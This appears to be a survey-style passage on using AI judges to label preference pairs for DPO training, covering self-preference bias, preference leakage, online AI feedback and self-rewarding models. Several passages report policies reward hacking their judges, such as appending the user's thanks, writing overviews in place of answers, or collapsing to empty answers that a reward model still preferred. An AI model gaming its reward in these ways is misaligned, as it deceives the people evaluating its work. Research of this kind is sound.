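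$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the fractions are 80% and 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. The overall figure can also hide the problem, since one model may use a notation more often in maths and less often elsewhere. The differences then cancel in total, but the notation still predicts the label within each subject. With a large pool of models and a judge that scores only quality, the feature would sometimes appear in the preferred response and sometimes in the rejected one. Cui and colleagues used a mixed pool in 2023 for this reason.

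Curci and colleagues made several new versions of an existing judged dataset, each with answers from a single pair of models and labels based on model size instead of a judge. They then trained on the original and the new versions. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points from 38.75, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 on average. Their other policies, from four model families, also did worse on single-pair data. The judge can't be credited with the whole difference, because the original dataset also had answers from many models. Adding more answering models while still labelling by size recovered part of the loss for most policies.

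This result conflicts with that of Geng and colleagues, who matched the judged data on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger model of the same family (55.0 against 54.8). The two groups drew their answers from different generating models, and the superficial differences between a large model's answers and those of its small relative may be worse in some pairs of models than in others.

### Olmo 3 uses both

The Allen Institute's next recipe combines the two kinds of label. For the instruction-following version of *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers made delta pairs by ranking Qwen3 32B's answers above Qwen3 0.6B's, and added pairs judged by GPT-4.1. They found it critical to widen the quality gap between the answers in the judged pairs. For the 7B model, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a mixture of 125,000 pairs of each kind plus 10,000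 multi-turn conversations. GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models.

Removing the judge doesn't remove the familiar biases. *Olmo 3* observes that delta pairs have their own length bias, because larger models write longer answers. The sycophancy study measured how often the model goes along with a user's claim when it shouldn't, and found that this rate more than doubled during the DPO stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the delta pairs alone, so the judge did better on this measure than the rule that replaced it.

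## Judges that favour text from related models

GPT-4 wrote some of the answers that it scored for UltraFeedback. Such a judge may rate its own answers above equally good ones from other models. This self-preference can extend to models from the same family or models trained on the judge's writing. An ordinary reward model only produces scores, so it has no answers of its own to favour. If self-preference affects DPO training, the problem comes from using an AI judge that also writes answers.

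### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge that usually picks its own answers may simply write better ones. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes to tell the difference. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For each judge they calculated

$$P(\text{judge picks its own} \mid \text{people pick it}) - P(\text{judge picks the rival} \mid \text{people pick the rival})$$

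When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When people preferred the rival's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 (42.5%). The difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. Three weaker models undervalued their own answers.

Noisy human votes can inflate this measure. If GPT-4's answer were better in 95% of pairs and people picked the wrong answer 10% of the time, a judge that never made a mistake would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes for its rivals, giving it a bias score of 0.67. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes a similar problem with early measures, which could count a strong model as biased for correctly preferring its own answers to a weak model's.

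Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, kept the answers fixed and changed the judge instead. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so any favouritism was towards a relative. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average share of support that judge $j$ gives to family $c$, with a tie counting as half. It breaks down into

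$$P(j,c) = \tfrac12 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the general strength of the family's answers and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives $\tfrac43(b_c + \gamma_{cc})$, which mixes strength with favouritism. Comparing what the same family's answers get from different judges gives $\tfrac43\gamma_{cc}$, so the strength drops out.

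The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, 16 points more than it gave the other families on average. But the other three judges also tended to prefer Qwen's answers, giving them 54.4% support, so the Qwen judge's lift for its own family was 7.6 points. The Yi judge seemed unbiased when its support for Yi was compared only with its support for other families, but it also had a lift of 7.6 points, which the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden. Gemma's lift was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4. Answer order had a larger effect, since swapping it changed the winner in 55% of pairs. Developers can balance out that error by randomising the order, but this doesn't remove favouritism towards a family.

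Tasks with checkable answers give a cleaner test. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass failing code when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. It was the most accurate judge, with 97% of verdicts correct, so this ratio is relative to a low error rate. Most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2. On a set of simple formatting instructions, only two of twelve judges showed a statistically clear bias. On those instructions, the bias was worst when judges compared two answers directly, which is a common way to label pairs for DPO.

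*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that strong models are often justified in preferring their own answers. Unjustified self-preference occurs mostly on questions that the judge itself gets wrong, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduces it. Pombal and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not help on the formatting task. The bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates a positive self-bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for two weaker Claude models, and a negative one for Llama 3 8B.

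### Recognition or familiarity?

Judges might favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. As recognition improved, self-preference grew roughly in proportion. The researchers do not claim to have proved that recognition causes self-preference.

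Self-preference may have a simpler explanation, which doesn't require judges to recognise their own writing. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and naturally gives its own writing a high one. If judges favour probable text, they will therefore tend to favour their own. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they could test favoured probable answers more strongly than people did, and that for most judges it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. They couldn't check this for GPT-4 because its text probabilities were not available.

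Later results suggest that familiarity accounts for some of the bias, but not all of it. In the four-family experiment, Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though they caution that the adjustment doesn't establish a cause. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference tracked self-recognition and answer length more closely than probability. In comparisons between English and Chinese answers, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's preference for a text and how improbable the text was under that judge.

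### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from the judge's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare these "students". On AlpacaEval 2.0, two of the judges reached opposite conclusions about the same pair:

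| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Li and colleagues calculate a "preference leakage score" from such a table. GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95% across the two judges. When GPT-4o, its own teacher, is the judge, the win rate is 9.15 points higher, a difference equal to 19.9% of the average. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9%, and the score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched, the score roughly equals the number of points by which switching judges changes the win rate.

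Averaged over AlpacaEval and a harder benchmark, the score for this pair was 23.6%. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is not universal. Li and colleagues also varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Writer of the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers, reusing the same prompts | 19.3% |
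| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

The judges were bad at identifying their students' answers. GPT-4o was right 52% of the time when choosing between two answers, about the same as guessing. But a small classifier picked the right student out of three 82% of the time, so the students had acquired recognisable styles. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges are therefore unlikely to have favoured their students because they recognised them, and inherited style is a more likely cause.

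All of these students learned by supervised fine-tuning. With DPO, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that learning from pairs makes memorising the training data less likely, but the two experiments differ in more than the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to copy answers written by its future judge. For DPO, the researchers first trained the student on human-written data, then had it write both answers in each pair while GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between them. To test the effect of the loss alone, they would also have to run DPO on answers written by the judges.

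The 5.2% is also hard to distinguish from zero, because rewording the judges' instructions moved leakage scores on the harder benchmark by 3 to 10 points. The experiment does show that a judge causes far less leakage by choosing between answers than by writing them, at least in one round of training.

### Teacher preference bias

Labelling with a large proprietary model is expensive, so some developers fine-tune a smaller open model on its verdicts to use as the judge. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the smaller judge inherits the larger one's favouritism. They trained Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations, then tested it on pairs of answers from the OffsetBias dataset. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately worse answer, for example one that went off topic or added factual errors, and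 another model wrote the better one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data for the Mistral-7B judge | Agreement with human votes (Arena-Human) | Correct on OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5's verdicts | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts | 56.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4's verdicts, corrected using GPT-3.5 | 59.8% | 39.1% |
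| GPT-4's verdicts, corrected using Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 37.3% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts improved agreement with people but made the judge much worse at rejecting GPT-4's bad answers. When Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, the judge trained by GPT-4 still scored lower on OffsetBias than the one trained by GPT-3.5, at 18.0% against 23.0%. Some of the bias must therefore come from the explanations. A preference for fluent but wrong text could also explain part of the result, since GPT-4 wrote every bad answer in the test.

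The remedy adds a second model as an assistant. Liu and colleagues train a DPO model on pairs where GPT-4 and the assistant agree, then use its implicit reward to discard labels that lack a clear winner. The assistant also lists serious flaws in both answers and revises GPT-4's explanations to account for them. The corrected judge still picks the wrong answer about six times in ten. Training on Qwen's verdicts alone already reached 36.0%, so most of the gain in the Qwen version could have come from replacing GPT-4. The extra steps improved agreement with human votes. The results also depend on how strictly the method filters labels. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, a looser threshold gave 27.7% on OffsetBias and a stricter one gave 23.9%.

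An explicit reward model trained on GPT-4's labels, such as UltraRM, could pick up the same bias and favour GPT-4's answers, even though it generates none itself.

### Many authors or one policy

How self-preference affects DPO depends on who wrote the answers. In a dataset with many authors, it can determine which author's style the trained model adopts. If a judge picks a related model's answer 56.7% of the time when both answers are equally good, in line with the average lift of 6.7 points in the four-family experiment, the related author gets a score bonus of $\log(0.567/0.433) \approx 0.27$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal DPO solution multiplies the odds of that author's kind of answer by $e^{2.7}$, or about 15.

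The policy can't see who wrote an answer, so in practice it has to learn the judge's bonus for related models from clues such as headings. Curci and colleagues rely on a large pool of authors to remove such clues, but they assume the judge chooses on quality alone. Suppose the judge is biased towards a related model that uses headings in 80% of its answers, while other models use them in 30%. In pairs that include the related model, headings then predict the label about 53% of the time, compared with 75% if that model always won. The clue is weaker still across UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 would have answered only about a quarter of the prompts.

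When one policy writes both answers, as in the DPO experiment on preference leakage, a bonus for the author cancels out because both answers receive it. A preference for probable text does not cancel. Write $q(x,y)$ for an answer's quality, $\ell(x,y)$ for the average log-probability per token that the judge assigns to it, and $\kappa$ for the strength of the preference. If the judge's score is $q + \kappa\ell$, DPO ideally ends at

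$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y) + \kappa\,\ell(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy drifts towards text to which the judge assigns high probability, even though the judge has written none of the training answers. Awuni and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in this probability adds 0.144 to the log-odds of winning. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ would then multiply the odds that the policy produces that answer by about 4. Two answers from the same policy probably differ less than answers from two model families, so the actual effect should be weaker. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy already tends to write text that the judge rates as probable, so this preference would reinforce that tendency.

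### Evaluating with a relative of the training judge

A developer who compared the two Mistral students above using only GPT-4o would conclude that GPT-4o's answers made better training data. With only Gemini, they would conclude the opposite. The same problem arises after DPO if the evaluator shares the training judge's biases.

Suppose training lowers a policy's real quality by 0.2 points but adds 0.6 points to its score from the training judge through that judge's biases. The training judge's score then rises by 0.4. The score from a related model with half the bias rises by 0.1, and only an evaluator with none of the bias shows the 0.2 loss. Evaluating with a different model from the same family can therefore seem to confirm an improvement independently when quality has fallen.

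In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a system to rank children's stories by cultural relevance, using one judge for the training labels and a judge from another family for the final scores. The second judge is not used for training, choosing settings or deciding when to stop. Using it even to pick the best of twenty training runs would optimise the system for its preferences. *CoEval* (2026) applies a similar rule to model rankings by excluding any judge from the same company as the model it would score.

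A judge and a model from different companies can still be related. The Mistral judge trained by GPT-4 would pass a check of company names against GPT-4's answers, despite being wrong on 82% of the OffsetBias pairs. A panel of judges helps if their biases differ. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among models from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues found that telling the judge to be impartial did not help with answers from models related to GPT-4. Their measure of bias fell, from 17.8 to 7.3, only when they adjusted the judge's verdicts using a separate set of examples.

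## Online AI feedback: a judge that labels each new pair

Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced online AI feedback (OAIF) in 2024. Its judge compares answers throughout training, and only those the policy has just written, whereas GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's data in advance. A reward model does the same job in RLHF, so researchers can run the same training loop with either and compare the results.

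### One training step

Guo and colleagues used models from Google's PaLM 2 family for both roles. The policy was the smallest version (XS), already fine-tuned on the task, and the judge was the largest (L). Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two answers from the current policy.
2. Give the judge the criteria, the prompt and both answers, and ask it to output "1" or "2". Its probabilities for these two tokens serve as a preference score.
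3. Ask again with the answers in the opposite order and average the two scores. The answer with the higher average becomes the chosen one.
4. Update the policy on this pair with the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$, then start again with a new prompt.

The second call corrects for judges that lean towards one position. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes second but 40% when it comes first. With a single call, the choice between A and B would depend on their order. Averaging the two calls gives A 55%, so A is chosen whichever comes first.

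The loop uses a lot of labels. Guo and colleagues saw the policy's behaviour change after about 2,000 steps of 128 pairs each. That is about 256,000 comparisons, four times the number of prompts in UltraFeedback.

### Why no gradient passes through the judge

In online DPO, the policy's weights affect the loss in two ways. They set the probabilities in the formula, as in offline DPO, and they also determine which answers the policy samples for the judge to compare. Guo and colleagues differentiate only through the probabilities. They treat each pair as fixed data once the judge has labelled it, so the gradient contains no information about how the judge would have reacted to slightly different wording.

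This may look like protection against exploitation, but PPO doesn't differentiate through its reward model either. It only needs the score. The first step of online DPO is in fact an ordinary reinforcement-learning step. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to another fresh answer from the policy. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a weight of one half. Averaged over all pairs and labels, the update is

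$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(2w(y)-1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 2\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[w(y)]$$

where $w$ stays fixed during differentiation. The $-1$ drops out because adding a constant to every answer's reward changes nothing on average. What remains is the standard policy gradient, with the judge's win rate as the reward. On later steps DPO's weighting of pairs holds the policy back much as a KL penalty would. A policy can therefore learn to exploit a judge by trial and error without any gradient from it.

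### What the human raters preferred

Human raters scored answers from 1 to 5 and compared OAIF with offline DPO on three standard tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones.

| Task | Online DPO wins | Ties | Offline DPO wins | Average quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
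| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

The loop worked equally well with other losses. On summaries, online IPO beat offline IPO by 64.81% to 3.71%, and the gap was even larger for SLiC.

In these comparisons, the offline runs used human labels on a fixed set of answers, while the online runs used PaLM 2-L's labels on the policy's own answers. The gain could therefore come from the fresh answers, the labels or both.

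Tang and colleagues found that online training beat offline training when both were based on the same preference data. They also improved offline training by using fixed answers from a model close to the starting policy. So fresh answers probably account for some of the gain here too.

Guo and colleagues' test of smaller judges shows that the labels matter too. They repeated the summary experiment with judges of three sizes and had Gemini Pro, another Google model, compare the results. The table gives online DPO's win rate against each alternative.

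| Judge | Starting model | Offline DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.8% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 87.46% |

With either of the smaller judges, online DPO lost to offline DPO trained on human labels, so fresh answers did not make up for a weak judge. Human raters saw less of a difference, giving the policy trained with the XS judge an average score of 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO. The result varies by task and policy. With PaLM 2-S as the policy on the helpfulness task, online DPO with the weaker XS judge beat offline DPO, with a win rate of 59.44%.

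Win rates judged by Gemini Pro during training show no sign of overoptimisation in the online run. On summaries, offline DPO's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's was still rising several thousand steps later. But Gemini Pro was given the same kind of prompt as the training judge, and it agreed with human preferences only about 70% of the time on these tasks. A bias shared by the two models would not have shown up in these win rates.

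### The same judge with and without a reward model

Guo and colleagues made one comparison that bears on whether a judge is just a reward model under another name. Their baselines included reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model labels a fixed set of answers, a reward model learns from those labels, and reinforcement learning optimises the policy for the reward model's score. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, as it did for online DPO. The researchers then ran online DPO a second time, with RLAIF's reward model instead of PaLM 2-L choosing the better answer in each new pair.

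The resulting policy was better than the RLAIF policy, but it won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct judgments. PaLM 2-L was the original source of the preferences in both online runs, but it labelled every new pair in one and influenced the other only through a reward model trained beforehand on other answers.

Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the policy drifting away from the answers the reward model was trained on. The reward model may also have been a poor copy of PaLM 2-L from the start, since it had to learn PaLM 2-L's preferences from a limited number of examples. Measuring how often the two models agreed at the beginning and end of the policy's training would help tell these explanations apart. If drift is the cause, agreement should fall as the policy changes, and retraining the reward model on new answers should restore it. Guo and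 colleagues mention retraining but consider it too complicated and expensive.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Gemini Pro was the only evaluator. If large language models share some preferences that a reward model reproduces poorly, Gemini Pro would favour the policy trained directly on PaLM 2-L's labels even if people saw little difference. In a four-way comparison, human raters picked OAIF's online DPO 58% of the time and RLAIF 3%, but those two methods also differ in their training algorithm.

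The advantage of asking the judge directly also appears in ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't depend on DPO. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) introduced direct-RLAIF, in which a language model supplies the reward during training without a trained reward model. This method matched or outperformed standard RLAIF. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the language model scores each answer from 1 to 10, which avoids the "staleness" of a reward model trained on the initial policy's answers.

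The judge's advantage over a reward model may depend on the policy changing during training, however. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) compared a reward model with a language-model judge for selecting training pairs from a fixed dataset. Their quality ratings differed on answers to 10,000 prompts, and DPO worked better with the reward model's selection. A reward model doesn't become outdated when the dataset is fixed, so this result fits Guo and colleagues' explanation, though the two studies used different models and can't settle whether it is right.

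### Does OAIF do without a reward model?

Guo and colleagues present OAIF as a method that needs no reward model. This is correct if the term means a separate network trained on preference pairs. Developers don't have to train one or keep it from going stale. But the loop still needs something to rank every new pair, and the software lets either an AI judge or a reward model do it. According to the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library, developers can replace the judge in online DPO with a reward model by changing a few lines and leaving the rest of the trainer the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines online DPO with a reward model as the scorer, and lists the need for one as its disadvantage compared with standard DPO.

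The judge takes over the reward model's role in training. The under-30% result shows that it can perform this role differently from a reward model trained on the judge's labels.

### The prompt as the reward specification

To change what a reward model prefers, developers have to collect new labels and train it again. With a judge they can edit a paragraph. Guo and colleagues tested this with length. They trained three policies on the helpfulness task, changing only the judge's instructions:

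| Instructions to the judge | Average length in tokens | Human quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more helpful and honest answer | about 120 | 4.08 |
| The same, but prefer the shorter answer when quality is similar | about 90 | 3.72 |
| Prefer the most helpful, honest and shortest answer | about 40 | 3.26 |

The second prompt uses length only as a tie-breaker, yet it shortened answers by a quarter. Two answers from the same policy are often similar in quality, so a tie-breaker can decide many pairs. Each rewording of the prompt changed the reward and therefore the policy's answers.

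The human ratings fell as the answers got shorter, although even the shortest answers scored above the starting model's. Some of this fall must come from lost content, since a 40-token reply can't explain much. Raters may also favor longer answers, which would exaggerate the loss.

The same ambiguity affects the main result. Without any instruction about length, the judge pushed OAIF's policy towards significantly longer answers than the other methods produced, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that both human and AI evaluators often prefer long answers. They therefore grouped the summaries by length and compared ratings within each group. OAIF was still rated higher, so length doesn't explain all of its advantage.

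In early runs, the policy also began to follow its answers with the user's next message, in which the user thanked it for being so helpful. Guo and colleagues added a sentence to the judge's prompt telling it to treat such answers as unhelpful, and the behaviour stopped. They present this as further evidence that the prompt controls the reward. The behaviour also looks like reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting a gap in the specification. The starting model may already have tended to continue the conversation, but the judge clearly had not discouraged it.

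The repair was easy because anyone who read the answers could see the trick. Slight overconfidence in a policy's answers would be much harder to notice, and someone has to notice a flaw before they can write an instruction against it.

More detailed instructions can leave gaps too. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) replaces general criteria with a list of specific requirements for each prompt, to make answers easier to check. In initial experiments, policies trained to complete the checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which the researchers suspected was reward hacking.

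In another approach, a stronger model corrects the judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments. The same model grades the plans, guided by written feedback from the larger Claude Opus 4.5. The paper calls the grader a "proxy reward model", even though it is a general-purpose language model following instructions.

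### Asking for scores instead of preferences

A judge that only picks the better answer discards information, as Zephyr's training pairs did. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the judge rate each answer on its own from 1 to 10. They first tested whether scores or comparisons agreed better with human preferences, using ten language models as judges on the same three tasks as Guo and colleagues. Scores agreed more often in all 28 cases where both were available. For Qwen2-72B on summaries, scores matched human preferences 74.97% of the time and comparisons 71.35%.

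Position bias helps to explain the difference. When the answer that people preferred moved from first to second place, the judges' average agreement with people rose from 63.03% to 69.30%, and Llama-3.1-70B's agreement on summaries rose from 27.53% to 93.80%. A judge that is given one answer at a time can't have this bias. But He and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each order and then averaged the results, whereas OAIF averages the judge's scores from the two orders before picking a winner, which can cancel a consistent bias towards one position. He and colleagues' figures may therefore understate how well a pairwise judge performs in OAIF.

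Their training method, Direct Advantage Regression (DAR), samples four answers to each prompt and calculates the "advantage" of each, which is its score minus the average of the four. The policy then imitates its own answers, with much more weight on those that scored well. One coefficient, $\alpha$, penalises distance from the reference model, and another, $\lambda$, penalises distance from the current policy $\pi_t$. With $s$ for the judge's score, the ideal result of one round is

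$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lambda}}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\frac{\lambda}{\alpha+\lambda}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\alpha+\lambda}\right)$$

If this update is repeated until the policy stops changing, then $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(s(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

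This is the RLHF solution again, with the judge's score as the reward, so the judge is a reward function by construction. The solution doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, because the judge outputs a score directly. A judge that rates answers one at a time also can't produce cyclic preferences.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B as the judge, then had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. Each cell gives the win rate, then the average answer length in characters. RLOO, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, used the same scores as DAR.

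| Method | Training signal | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human preferences | 67.17%, 160 | 81.34%, 275 | 77.91%, 115 |
| Online DPO | Judge's preferences | 78.47%, 207 | 89.77%, 654 | 83.55%, 45 |
| RLOO | Judge's scores | 80.23%, 162 | 88.33%, 379 | 84.59%, 49 |
| DAR | Judge's scores | 98.27%, 250 | 92.67%, 362 | 85.84%, 51 |

He et al. conclude that scores are the more informative kind of feedback, and report that methods using them needed three to five times fewer labels. The final win rates support that conclusion less clearly, because RLOO used the judge's scores and still finished within two points of online DPO on every task. Most of DAR's lead must therefore come from its algorithm.

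DAR also makes little use of fine differences between scores. In effect, it copies the above-average answers and ignores the rest. It rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of one, divides them by 0.05, takes the exponential and caps the weight at 20. At the start of training, an answer only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, while one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05.

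The lengths differ more than the win rates. On helpfulness, online DPO's answers grew to 654 characters, more than twice the length after offline DPO, while answers from both methods that used scores stayed below 400. Comparing answers may lead a judge to prefer longer ones, but the DPO loss could also be responsible, since the judging format and the algorithm changed together. Running DPO on pairs ranked by the judge's scores would separate the two effects. On harmlessness, every online method shortened the answers to about 50 characters or fewer, barely enough for a refusal. The policy can drift towards longer or shorter answers, depending on what the judge is instructed to reward.

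### Reward models and GPT-5 judges in the same loop

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) ran online DPO with three trained reward models and with judges from the GPT-5 family. It mainly tested whether careful selection of pairs improves training (it mostly didn't), but it also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks that need no judge. The table shows the harmlessness runs with randomly selected pairs. The labeller used to train each policy also measured its win rate against the starting model.

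| Labeller | Win rate across three policies | Change in benchmark accuracy (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small reward model | 74–98% | −11.5, −5.3, −12.4 points |
| Beaver-7B, a reward model chosen for safety | 55–86% | −1.3, 0.0, −9.6 points |
| Skywork, a strong 8B reward model | 61–77% | +0.2, +1.2, +0.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini, a prompted judge | 69–86% | +0.1, +0.5, +0.3 points |

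In one of the Gemma runs with Beaver, the policy exploited the reward model by shortening its answers. They averaged 206 characters before training and 59 after 200 steps. From step 500 onwards, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet Beaver preferred them to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. GPT-5-mini would probably not have preferred the empty answers, because it was instructed to judge whether an answer was helpful and complete as well as harmless.

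No group of runs with a GPT-5 judge lost more than 0.1 points of benchmark accuracy on average. This is weaker evidence for judges than it seems, because Oh and colleagues set the learning rate five times lower with the GPT-5 judges than with the reward models, which gave those policies less opportunity to collapse. Skywork did no damage on harmlessness either, so a strong reward model can be as safe as a judge on the same task. But on UltraFeedback prompts, Skywork's policies lost about 10 points on average, with large differences between repeated runs, while DeBERTa's gained about one. A labeller that was safe on one task could therefore fail on another, and its win rate was not a reliable sign of failure.

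## Self-Rewarding Language Models: the policy as its own judge

In the online experiments described so far, the labeller stayed the same while the policy changed. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both policy and labeller, so each round of DPO also changes the judge for the next round. They wanted to avoid the limit that a frozen reward model puts on training, since it can't improve as the policy does. A policy that judges itself might get better at both tasks.

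"Self-Rewarding Language Models" says that the model "acts as its own reward model" and describes the method as a way to train a self-improving one. By the paper's own account, then, the judge has taken the reward model's place. It is still an open question whether this kind of reward model gets better or worse as training goes on.

### One round of training

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations with human rankings of the answers. They used 3,200 questions with good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An earlier version of the model wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. This training produced the first model, $M_1$. Human preferences enter the training data only at this stage.

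A round then goes as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) writes new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant questions.
2. $M_1$ writes four answers to each prompt.
3. $M_1$ scores every answer three times out of 5, with a short justification each time, and the three scores are averaged. The rubric is additive. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, for covering much of the question, for being useful, for being clear and well organised, and for showing expertise without padding.
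4. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If all four tie, the prompt yields no pair.
5. DPO on these pairs, at $\beta = 0.1$, turns $M_1$ into $M_2$.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs. $M_2$ then wrote and scored its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for training $M_3$.

Suppose the judge's average scores for four answers are 4.67, 4.33, 4.00 and 3.67. DPO trains the model to prefer the first answer to the last, whether the gap reflects quality or a quirk of the judge. Choosing the extremes amplifies any consistent quirk. If scores and some feature of the answers both follow normal curves, pairing the best and worst of four makes the average gap in that feature about 1.8 times as large as with only two answers.

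None of the rubric's five points mentions correctness, although a judge might count it under usefulness or expertise. Before the model was trained on any judging examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs under this rubric but only 26.6% under a multiple-choice version of the five-point scale.

The judging examples mattered too. Without them, the model gave most answers a 4, the first round produced only 541 usable pairs, and later models improved much less. Yuan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that had received full marks, without any rejected answers. This did not improve the model, much as imitating UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers had not helped Zephyr.

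### Results over three models

| | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
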